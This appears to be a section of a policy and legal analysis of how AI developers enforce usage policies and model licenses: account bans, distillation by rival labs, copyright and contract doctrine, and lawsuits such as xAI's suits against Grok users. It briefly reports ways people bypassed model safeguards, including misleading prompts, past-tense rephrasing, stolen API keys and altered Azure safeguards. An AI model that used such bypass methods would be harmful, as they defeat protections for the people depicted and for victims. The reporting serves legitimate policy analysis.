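The total number of accounts Anthropic bans is a weak measure of misuse, because it combines bans for prohibited uses with bans for breaking the terms of service or the rules on supported countries. It also doesn't correspond to a number of people, since one person can open hundreds of accounts and a company with thousands of employees can use a single account. A rise in the total could result from more misuse, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups. The total also excludes violations that Anthropic missed and doesn't separate out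 mistaken bans.

A rate is more informative than a count because it shows how common breaches are. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations in the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent of conversations involved requests that broke its election rules. The second figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about five conversations. It also depends on Anthropic's own reading of its policy, and a deception campaign may look harmless when each conversation is judged separately. Still, it suggests that most people who discuss politics with Claude are not trying to manipulate an election.

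Anthropic's case report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users and surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and cautions that they "aren't typical misuse". The report's 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud therefore don't indicate how common each is.

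One of the cyber cases involved a Russian-speaking operator who spied on Ukrainian and European government targets. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard, according to *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026). In every case, Anthropic banned the accounts, strengthened its safeguards and, where it thought appropriate, told authorities and other companies.

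The same cases show why a ban can come too late. Some attackers completed a break-in within two or three hours, and single operators attacked dozens of victims at once. A provider that needs a day to confirm its suspicions may close the account after the attacker has taken the data. The ban then protects only later victims, and only if the attacker doesn't find another way to access a model.

### Where enforcement stops

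A provider can investigate only the records it keeps. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the provider from storing their requests or the model's answers after it delivers the answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back through a month of conversations to see whether 20 unusual requests belong to one operation. Even without such an agreement, Anthropic's commercial terms treat what customers send and receive as confidential and require the company to destroy it promptly on request, with exceptions for legal obligations and backups. Hospitals have good reason to want this protection for patient records, but it would also help a customer hide misuse.

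Resale creates a different problem, because the provider can see the reseller's account but not the reseller's customers. If one of a reseller's thousand customers uses the model to plan a fraud, the provider may have to either tolerate the traffic or cut off all of them. Anthropic bans unauthorized resale. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. A site that sells raw access to GPT-6 needs this approval, but an ordinary application built on a model, such as a travel site's chatbot, does not.

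A ban is meant to keep out a person, but the provider can close only an account. Anthropic forbids banned users from opening a new account, using someone else's, or getting access through a friend. To enforce this, it has to recognize them when they return. It can ask business customers to verify their identity, which makes it harder to come back but also burdens honest customers. Identity checks help less when the account belongs to somebody else. One of the attackers in Anthropic's September report was a hacktivist using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Canceling a stolen key cuts off the thief but also disrupts the customer it was stolen from.

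### Competitors that train on a model's answers

Rival developers have posed the hardest test of account closure. Companies often use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models this way. OpenAI's 2026 policy also bans using its models to write training tasks, grade answers or select data for a substitute model, even if another company does the training. OpenAI justifies the ban on safety grounds, because distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI's business, and Klyman had already noted that developers use these policies to keep competitors out.

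In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit alleging that it had downloaded pirated books for training.

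Detection and account closures do not appear to have stopped Moonshot and DeepSeek, since Anthropic's September report attributed even more traffic to them than before. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarized the figures in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, made through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is more exchanges, through fewer accounts, than Anthropic had attributed in February to all three companies combined. DeepSeek accounted for over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July.

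Anthropic also accused Moonshot of quietly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers. Those customers would have had no reason to know about Anthropic's usage policy, and no Anthropic accounts for the company to close.

The two sets of figures are not a controlled comparison, because Anthropic may have become better at attributing traffic and the campaigns may have lasted for different lengths of time. Both also come from the company making the accusation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in an advisory on September 8, and that Anthropic named seven laboratories. It adds that neither disclosure measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Caixin's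 *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the US accusations as having no basis in fact or law.

Even with those doubts, judging by the figures, account closures do not seem to have kept out well-funded companies that could replace their accounts, though they probably raised those companies' costs and interrupted their work. Closure can severely harm a small firm whose product depends on a single account in its own name, so it works best on the customers who are easiest to identify. A provider can respond to the others by tightening identity checks, sharing what it knows with governments and competitors, or suing.

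## Whether a court would enforce the terms

A developer that sues over a breach has to show that its terms give it a legal right against the person who broke them. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, reviewed the claims a developer might bring in a US court. They doubt that most terms give developers such a right, and concluded that use restrictions face "an uphill battle". Courts have since ruled on several of the same legal points, mostly in disputes over copying data from websites, and some rulings favor the people who write the terms.

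These doubts affect a sizable minority of downloadable models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8 percent of the top 500 models had custom licenses with use restrictions. Another 3.4 percent were Gemma models, which had a separate policy.

In a hypothetical case, person A downloads a language model from its developer's page, clicks to accept the OpenRAIL-M license, and gives person B a copy with the license file attached. B fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) and posts the result under the MIT license, which has no use restrictions. Person C downloads B's version and uses it to send messages in a colleague's name. OpenRAIL-M forbids impersonating people without their consent and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its use restrictions. C has done what the license forbids, B has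 dropped the restrictions, and A seems to have followed the rules.

### Does anyone own the weights or the outputs?

Copyright would be the developer's best claim because, unlike a contract, it binds people who never agreed to any terms. If copyright protects the weights, B had no power to offer them under the MIT license, and C is probably infringing even though C trusted B.

US copyright law fairly clearly doesn't protect a model's outputs, because it requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, since the user says what to depict but the machine determines how it is depicted. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the courts refused to recognize copyright in a work whose only named author was a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* describes that decision as essentially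 applying the human-author requirement nationwide.

A person who selects, arranges or modifies AI-generated material creatively enough can still get copyright protection for the result, according to AUC Woodruff Library's *AI and Copyright in the US* (2026). The law firm Bilzin Sumberg notes that *Thaler* left open how much AI may contribute before a human author loses protection. But that author would be the user, not the company that trained the model, and the big developers' terms already give users whatever rights exist in the outputs.

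Weights are harder to classify, but Henderson and Lemley give two reasons why copyright probably doesn't cover them. First, no human writes them. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Second, weights are functional. Copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn inputs into outputs.

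A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, even though a machine produced it and hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a program a person wrote, whereas model weights have no human-written original. That seems right, but no court has settled the question. *Thaler* doesn't settle it because Thaler waived any argument that he was the author himself. A developer would claim authorship, pointing to thousands of decisions its staff made during training.

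The developer could also try to claim copyright in the weights through its selection of training data. That selection might count as creative, but most developers start from huge automated collections of web pages and take everything available, which involves little choice. The developer would also have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the data. That argument would be awkward for a company facing lawsuits from authors, because it comes close to admitting that the model contains their books.

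The software that runs the weights is more likely to qualify for copyright than the weights themselves, but it is usually simple, and C can run the model with another program.

*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, similarly finds that weights fit the existing categories poorly, calling them "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions." The developer in the example could accuse B and C of infringement but would probably lose.

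### A condition of the license or only a promise

If a court did recognize copyright in the weights, the developer would still need to show that the broken term was a condition of the license and not just a promise, because promises are enforceable only under contract law.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the main precedent in the developer's favor. In that case the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the terms of an open-source software license were enforceable copyright conditions. OpenRAIL-M makes its copyright grant subject to its other terms, so a developer could argue that the bans are conditions too.

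*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) makes that argument harder. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The court treated Blizzard's ban on bots that play World of Warcraft as a promise, because cheating at a game doesn't infringe its copyright.

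B is more exposed than C under this test. Distribution is one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, and B distributed the model without the terms that the license requires. C impersonated a colleague, which has no obvious connection to copying. BigCode's version of the license calls compliance with the bans "a condition", but that wording may not be enough if the banned use has no such connection.

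The developer could still argue that C's copy was unlicensed from the start, because B had no right to release it under the MIT license. But that argument doesn't depend on the impersonation, and would apply equally to someone who used B's version for a harmless purpose.

### Whether A and B made a contract

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law. US courts require little for an online agreement to be binding. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit distinguished these agreements by how the user accepts them. Courts enforce "clickwrap" terms, which the user must click to accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which only appear somewhere on a site. A "sign-in wrap", which tells people near the button that continuing means accepting the terms, falls between the two. Most courts want the link to the terms to be conspicuous.

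A user who clicks to accept a model's terms has a contract with the developer. Henderson and Lemley found that the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require users to do this. They also found Stable Diffusion on a third-party site that displayed no terms, and someone who got the model there would have a good argument that no contract existed.

B's position is less clear, because B received a license file but never clicked to accept it. The developer would have to prove that B knew about the terms and that using the model counted as accepting them. Someone able to fine-tune a model probably noticed the license file, but that would not by itself show agreement to the terms.

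The license required A to make the bans enforceable against B. If attaching a file was not enough to do that, A may have broken the license after all. If it was enough, B may have a contract with A rather than with the developer, and A has little reason to sue.

Companies with hosted models can avoid most of these problems by requiring an account. As of October 2024, OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT without a login, which made it harder to show that a particular user had agreed to the terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data for collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the data without logging in.

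Better consent screens would help a developer prove that a contract exists, but they might do little for the people who click through them. Newman and Sawicki see only limited potential in reforms that demand clearer consent.

### When copyright law defeats a contract

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable in court, because contract law is state law and federal copyright law can preempt it. Most courts decide whether section 301(a) of the Copyright Act preempts a claim by looking for an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from copyright infringement. They disagree about whether the defendant's agreement to the terms counts as an extra element.

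In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, enforced terms that banned commercial use of a database ProCD sold, although the buyer had signed nothing. The court reasoned that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright. On that view, copyright law almost never overrides a contract, because every contract involves an agreement, which copyright infringement does not.

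The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying the transcriptions and displaying them in search results. Genius couldn't sue for copyright infringement because it didn't own the lyrics. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law governs.

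The developer would therefore much prefer to sue B in Chicago than in New York. The outcome in California is harder to predict, and it matters a great deal because so many AI companies are based there. Henderson and Lemley say the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is "perhaps" one of the stricter courts, but a 2017 survey they cite, by the law professor Guy Rub, places it among the courts that generally let contract claims proceed.

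Copyright law could block a contract that restricts something copyright doesn't protect. The reasoning is that Congress deliberately left facts and ideas free for everyone, and state law shouldn't let companies restrict their use by contract. *Contractual Override* (2025), an article about contracts that override copyright's limits, points out that the statute makes a copyright owner's rights subject to sections 107 through 122. Section 107 protects fair use, so a contract that forbids fair use takes away something the statute gave the public.

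Judge William Alsup relied on similar reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California case about a company that collected and sold public posts from the social network X. He used a separate doctrine called conflict preemption, under which courts don't enforce state law if doing so would frustrate Congress's aims. Alsup found that X's terms would do this by letting X exclude others from posts it didn't own, overriding fair use, and giving X control over things like usernames and likes that Congress meant to leave free.

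Rub (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, praised Alsup for having "finally asked the right question". The ruling was also a clever way around precedent, since the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly refused to find contract claims expressly preempted. But a commentator on JD Supra questioned how usernames and likes could be grounds for preemption if they fall outside copyright law. An AI developer could similarly argue that if copyright law has nothing to do with model weights, it shouldn't stop people from making contracts about them. Henderson and Lemley think this is wrong, because preemption has long covered material that fails to qualify for protection, but they acknowledge that no case has directly decided the point for works produced by a machine.

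### What Reddit v. Anthropic changed

The most important later ruling favors those who write the terms. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had breached Reddit's user agreement by collecting posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit was really making a copyright claim. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

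Thompson held that Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use created obligations beyond those in copyright law, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). Her order referred to "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). OpenRAIL-M's ban on impersonation also restricts the purpose of use, so an AI developer could cite this reasoning against A or B.

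The ruling is weaker support than it looks, because it decided only which court would hear the case. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) argued that a defendant can move a state claim to federal court only in the rare case of "complete" preemption, and that the federal court should send the case back if there is any doubt. Ordinary preemption is a defense that the state court can still consider.

Anthropic raised that defense again in San Francisco in August. Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

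Reddit did less well in New York, where it sued Perplexity and SerpApi over similar conduct. *Judge: Perplexity, SerpApi Must Face Reddit's AI Scraping Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge there dismissed its unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted. The result suggests that the choice of court still matters, although these were not contract claims.

### Why a ban on impersonation is safer than a ban on competing

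Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more willing to enforce bans on harmful uses than bans on training a competing model. The competition bans closely resemble the terms in *ML Genius*, because a company that doesn't own its model's answers is trying to stop others from copying them and making something new. Alsup's objections also apply, particularly the one about fair use, because AI companies rely on fair use to defend their own training on other people's work.

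Competition bans also face problems outside copyright law. California voids agreements not to compete, and antitrust courts are suspicious of companies that make their customers promise not to become rivals. A defendant sued for copyright infringement could also allege copyright misuse, a doctrine that an appeals court used in *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* against a software license that banned competition for 99 years. Still, a court that follows *ProCD* could reject the preemption defense, and a judge might take seriously OpenAI's argument that its ban is partly for safety.

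The ban that C broke protects people's identities and would make sense even if copyright didn't exist. Similarly, a ban on malware protects the public from attacks, whoever owns the code. A court could see this purpose of protecting people as the extra element. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a case against the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch, which had used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign and sold copies of the shirts they wore in it. The surfers could sue because the company had done more than republish a photograph.

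Some responsible-use terms are less safe. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened to collect money from users if their infringement of other people's intellectual property cost the company money. That term is so close to copyright law that a court following *ML Genius* might hold it preempted. OpenRAIL-M's ban on publishing unlabeled machine-generated text also regulates publication, although its aim is to prevent deception. Vague terms are at greater risk too, and conflict preemption could threaten even clear ones if other courts adopt Alsup's approach. Alsup would spare state privacy laws, and Henderson and Lemley think restrictions on deception and election interference deserve similar treatment.

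The flow-down clause, which B broke, may be the weakest part of the license. It requires anyone who redistributes the model to attach the bans, so it concerns distribution. Courts are more willing to enforce terms about copying or distribution through copyright law, but copyright law is also most likely to preempt contract claims based on those terms. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, the developer has no copyright claim against B, and in New York it may have no contract claim either. The ban on impersonation supports a poor copyright claim but a better contract claim. However, without an enforceable flow-down clause, that ban may never bind C.

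### Why C is probably out of reach

C accepted only the MIT license, from B, and had no reason to think that another license existed, so the developer has no contract with C. Courts have sometimes let restrictions on a physical object or a piece of software bind later owners, but they are wary of restrictions on things that the person imposing them doesn't own. If the weights aren't anybody's property, there is no property for the restriction to attach to.

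The developer has no contract with a stranger who trains another model on answers that a user posted online. Even the user may not have broken the terms, since AI companies generally let their users share outputs.

The developer could instead sue someone further up the chain. It would have a claim against A if A had knowingly helped B get around the license. B is the obvious target because B removed the bans, but B didn't impersonate anyone and may be a student with no money. The developer could also accuse C of interfering with its contracts, but C didn't know about them, and courts have rejected similar claims or found them preempted.

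The developer is therefore least able to sue the person who did the harm. C's colleague may have a claim under impersonation or defamation law, but the license does not strengthen that claim.

### What the developer could win

Even if the developer proves that B made a contract and broke it, it still has to show what it lost. Alsup rejected part of X's case on this ground, quoting the California rule that "[a] breach of contract without damage is not actionable", as MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reported. The developer in the example gave its model away, and C hurt the colleague, not the developer. The developer could argue that the episode damaged its reputation, but it would struggle to put a dollar figure on that damage, especially if nobody knew which model C had used.

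A company that hosts its model may find it easier to show a loss, because misuse happens on its servers. It could try to recover the cost of investigating an attack or repairing a service. Its terms may limit how much it can recover, as Anthropic's do.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, is the best evidence that breaking online terms can be expensive. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the federal anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended in a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Because hiQ consented to the judgment, it is weak evidence of what LinkedIn could have proved at trial. LinkedIn also ran the website that hiQ was scraping, so its position was closer to OpenAI's than to that of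 a developer of a downloadable model.

A developer might want an injunction more than money. A court could order B to take down the MIT version or restore the original terms. That would stop new users from being misled, but it would not affect the copies that C and others already have.

### Hacking and anti-circumvention laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against accessing a computer without authorization, is now less useful to developers for enforcing their terms. Companies once used it against people who broke a website's terms, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Someone with permission to use a system no longer violates the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

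Some scholars argue that removing a model's safeguards could count as unauthorized access, because it unlocks abilities that the developer had blocked. That argument is weak for a downloaded model, because the developer gave A the entire file and left no locked part for B or C to break into. Tricking a hosted chatbot with a clever prompt is not much closer to hacking, since the user only asks questions and the model answers them.

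The Ninth Circuit read the Act narrowly again in August 2026. Amazon had told Perplexity not to use Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store, but Perplexity's browser assistant still shopped there for users. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, because the requests came from the user's browser. It limited the ruling to that technical design. It also noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service as a private contract. Ropes & Gray reads this as a warning to AI companies not to treat the decision as blanket permission.

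The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works, so it is of little use to a developer whose weights and outputs have no copyright. Reddit's circumvention claims against Perplexity and SerpApi survived the motion to dismiss, but Reddit had adequately alleged that copyright protected the posts behind its technical measures. A model's refusals are also a weak technical measure. Researchers have bypassed them simply by putting a request in the past tense, and the Copyright Office does not consider getting around a model's guardrails to be circumvention under the Act.

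Trespass and trade secret claims are not much stronger. In California, trespass to a computer requires harm to the computer or to the owner's legal interest in it. In November 2024 a court let X proceed with a trespass claim on that basis after X alleged that scraping had caused server failures, but using a downloaded model doesn't involve the developer's servers. A trade secret claim is weak when anyone can download the weights, because they are not secret.

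### When the terms are stronger

Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest for downloadable models that have changed hands several times. They accept that a court might well enforce some terms against a user who agreed to them directly, especially where courts follow *ProCD*. A business that opens an account with Anthropic, accepts its terms and uses Claude to write malware has far fewer defenses than C, because Anthropic knows who the customer is and can show when it agreed.

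A host can also close the account without going to court. If the customer then bypasses the login system to get back in, the host has a better claim under the hacking laws, because it has withdrawn permission and the customer has evaded an actual barrier.

Negotiated contracts should be even stronger. Alsup stressed that the case before him involved take-it-or-leave-it terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not a deal between "two sophisticated parties". When a large customer's lawyers have bargained over a restriction, it is hard to argue that the customer never agreed to it or that the developer is making rules for the whole world. The developer still has to prove a breach and a loss.

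AI companies may have reasons not to test their terms in court. A ruling against Reddit would help Anthropic in that case, but could also weaken the terms that Anthropic sets for Claude. If a company persuades a court to enforce its usage policy, websites may cite the decision in their lawsuits over training data. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this conflict may make AI companies reluctant to sue even over harmful uses, and that judges may have little sympathy for a company that ignores other people's terms while enforcing its own.

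A corporate customer may obey a restriction that a court would refuse to enforce, because even winning a lawsuit is expensive. Safety researchers may obey it too. Llama 3.2's policy forbids removing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so it could deter a university lab while having no effect on C. Newman and Sawicki discuss penalizing companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable terms as one remedy.

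### Outside the United States

Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under European Union and Canadian law. Copyright preemption, however, concerns the relationship between US federal and state law, so it would not be an obstacle in a European court applying European law. That could make the contract claim against A simpler, but C would still not have agreed to the license.

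Courts have not yet decided most of these points for AI models, so the strengths below are estimates under US law.

| Instrument | Claim | Main obstacle | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-restricted license | Breach of contract by someone who clicked to accept and then misused the model | Proving a loss | Moderate |
| Use-restricted license | Breach of contract by B, who dropped the bans | Proving that B agreed; preemption | Weak to moderate, depending on the court |
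| Use-restricted license | Copyright infringement by B | Copyright probably doesn't cover weights | Weak, but strong if a court finds that it does |
| Use-restricted license | Breach of contract by C | C never agreed | Very weak |
| Use-restricted license | Copyright infringement by C | Copyright probably doesn't cover weights; impersonation is not copying | Weak |
| Usage policy for a hosted model | Breach of a ban on harmful use | Proving a loss; preemption in some courts | Moderate |
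| Usage policy for a hosted model | Breach of a ban on training competitors | Preemption and competition law | Weak, but better where courts follow *ProCD* |
| Negotiated contract | Breach of a specific use restriction | Detecting the breach and proving a loss | Moderate to strong |
| Login controls on a hosted model | Unauthorized access under the CFAA | Showing that the user bypassed a real barrier | Moderate to strong |
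| Safeguards inside a downloaded model | Hacking or circumvention | The user already has the whole model, and copyright probably doesn't cover it | Very weak |

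## The lawsuits so far

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, AI developers had suspended accounts over forbidden uses, but none had asked a court for money or an injunction. That changed on July 14, 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued a user of its chatbot, Grok, and by late August it had sued a second. As of December 5, 2026, there was no known ruling in either case, and no known decision by any court on whether a use restriction on an AI model is enforceable.

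Terms of use also come up in other lawsuits about AI misuse, though usually in a smaller role.

| Case | Filed | Role of the terms | Result as of December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Harwood* | July 2026, federal court in Texas | xAI claims breach of its use restrictions | No known ruling |
| xAI's suit against Russell Bloodworth | By August 2026 | xAI claims breach of its terms | No known ruling |
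| *xAI v. St. Clair* | Early 2026, federal court in Texas | xAI claims breach of a clause on where users may sue | No known ruling |
| Microsoft's suit over stolen Azure access | December 2024, federal court in Virginia | Microsoft mentions its terms but makes no contract claim | Seizure of a website; no known final judgment |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025, state court in San Francisco | OpenAI cites the user's breach as a defense | No known ruling on that defense |
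| *People v. Sol Ecom* | August 2024, state court in San Francisco | None; the city relies on a statute | No known ruling on a model license |

### xAI's suits against Grok users

Police in South Carolina arrested Terry Harwood in February 2026 on charges of sexually exploiting minors. In its lawsuit, xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts and used misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards, turning ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexually explicit images. The company is seeking unspecified damages, a permanent injunction and a declaration that Harwood broke its terms, according to *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026).

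Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, described xAI's suit against a Grok user as apparently the first an AI company had brought against a user over its own system's output. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, more cautiously called it one of the first over explicit material.

xAI has a strong case for breach if its allegations are true. Its policy specifically forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualizing children, and the ban protects people rather than xAI's control over copying. Its loss is harder to prove. xAI says Harwood exposed it to legal risk and damaged its reputation, but it has not put a figure on either.

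xAI's answer to this problem is an indemnification clause, which makes a user cover the company's losses from claims that the user's conduct causes. If Harwood's alleged victims sue xAI, the company wants Harwood to pay. That would give it a measurable loss, but only if the victims sue, and the money would have to come from a 67-year-old man who is also facing criminal charges.

Harwood could argue that xAI encouraged what it now complains about. The company launched a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video in August 2025. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the new year. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) adds that Musk joined the trend of having Grok put people in bikinis, using a picture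 of himself. The argument is much weaker for sexualized images of children, which are illegal whatever a company encourages.

The second case is similar. xAI is suing Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, over sexual images created with Grok. The photographs were allegedly of his underage clients, according to Schonauer's *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). Several families are suing too. Bloodworth also faces over 200 charges, according to the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026).

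Both men are accused of serious crimes, so a win for xAI would reveal little about whether courts would enforce bans on lawful conduct. A judge who enforces a ban on child sexual abuse material might still refuse to enforce one on political campaigning.

### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Microsoft sued in December 2024, before Henderson and Lemley's article came out, but its case doesn't contradict their finding. The company sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. It accused a network it calls Storm-2139 of stealing customers' API keys, altering the service to bypass its safeguards, and reselling access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

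Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) notes that the company's terms of use prohibit this conduct. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) sued under the CFAA, the DMCA, and federal trademark and racketeering laws, and brought state-law claims for trespass and interfering with contracts, but it did not sue for breach of those terms. A contract claim would have been awkward, because people using a stolen key log in as somebody else and may never have accepted any terms.

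Microsoft also sued three people who, it said, did not appear to have made anything that violated its terms. Its claims against them required only that they had broken into the service, as it alleged. The case is therefore about unauthorized access, and Microsoft could win it without a ruling on any use restriction.

The judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). An earlier Microsoft case in the same court, unrelated to AI, suggests how this one might end. Microsoft won a default judgment and a permanent injunction in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021). A plaintiff can get a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit. This is a real victory, but it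 doesn't test the law well because nobody argues the other side.

The same could happen to xAI, since people facing criminal charges have good reason to say little in a civil case. Microsoft dropped its claims against a defendant in Illinois to avoid complications with possible criminal proceedings, though it kept the right to sue again.

### Accusations against competitors

Companies that train rival models on a developer's outputs look like better targets for lawsuits than individual users, because they have money and the developer can point to lost business. Yet no such lawsuit was known by December 5, 2026, despite repeated public accusations.

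In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service and called for a response from industry and policymakers. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

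A lawsuit would have to rely on a ban on competing, one of the terms courts are least likely to enforce. Collecting money from a company in China would also be hard. Either problem could explain the lack of lawsuits, and the public record doesn't show which matters more.

### When the provider is the defendant

A provider can also cite its terms after someone sues it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including wrongful death, negligence and defective design, but none for breach of contract.

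OpenAI responded in November that Raine had broken its terms. It said that users under 18 need a parent's consent and that it forbids using ChatGPT for self-harm, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to support resources more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. The family blames OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety.

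OpenAI cited the terms to argue that Raine's own conduct had caused or contributed to the harm, not to collect damages for a breach. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the filing, which describes that conduct as "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things. But the terms could also help the family, because the ban on self-harm is evidence that OpenAI foresaw this use, which weakens the claim that it was unforeseeable.

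OpenAI made a different argument in a case about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone. That position may be harder to defend the more closely a provider monitors its users for breaches.

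xAI has used its terms to try to control where people sue it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made of her. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), xAI then sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that the New York lawsuit itself breached its terms. In April 2026 St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's case, calling it "jurisdictional bullying".

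Such clauses are less useful against victims who never used the service. KQED describes another lawsuit over Grok's images, in which one plaintiff's father allegedly altered childhood photographs of her. She is not alleged to have used X, Musk's social network, so she would have a good argument that X's terms don't bind her.

Bans on misuse have not prevented lawsuits against developers either. xAI faces a class action over sexual images of children, and the plaintiffs added Stability AI to the suit in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If that is true, weak safeguards influenced him more than a written ban did.

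Victims may also get a court to order a company to take steps that its terms allow but don't require. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had voluntarily suspended the man's account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6.

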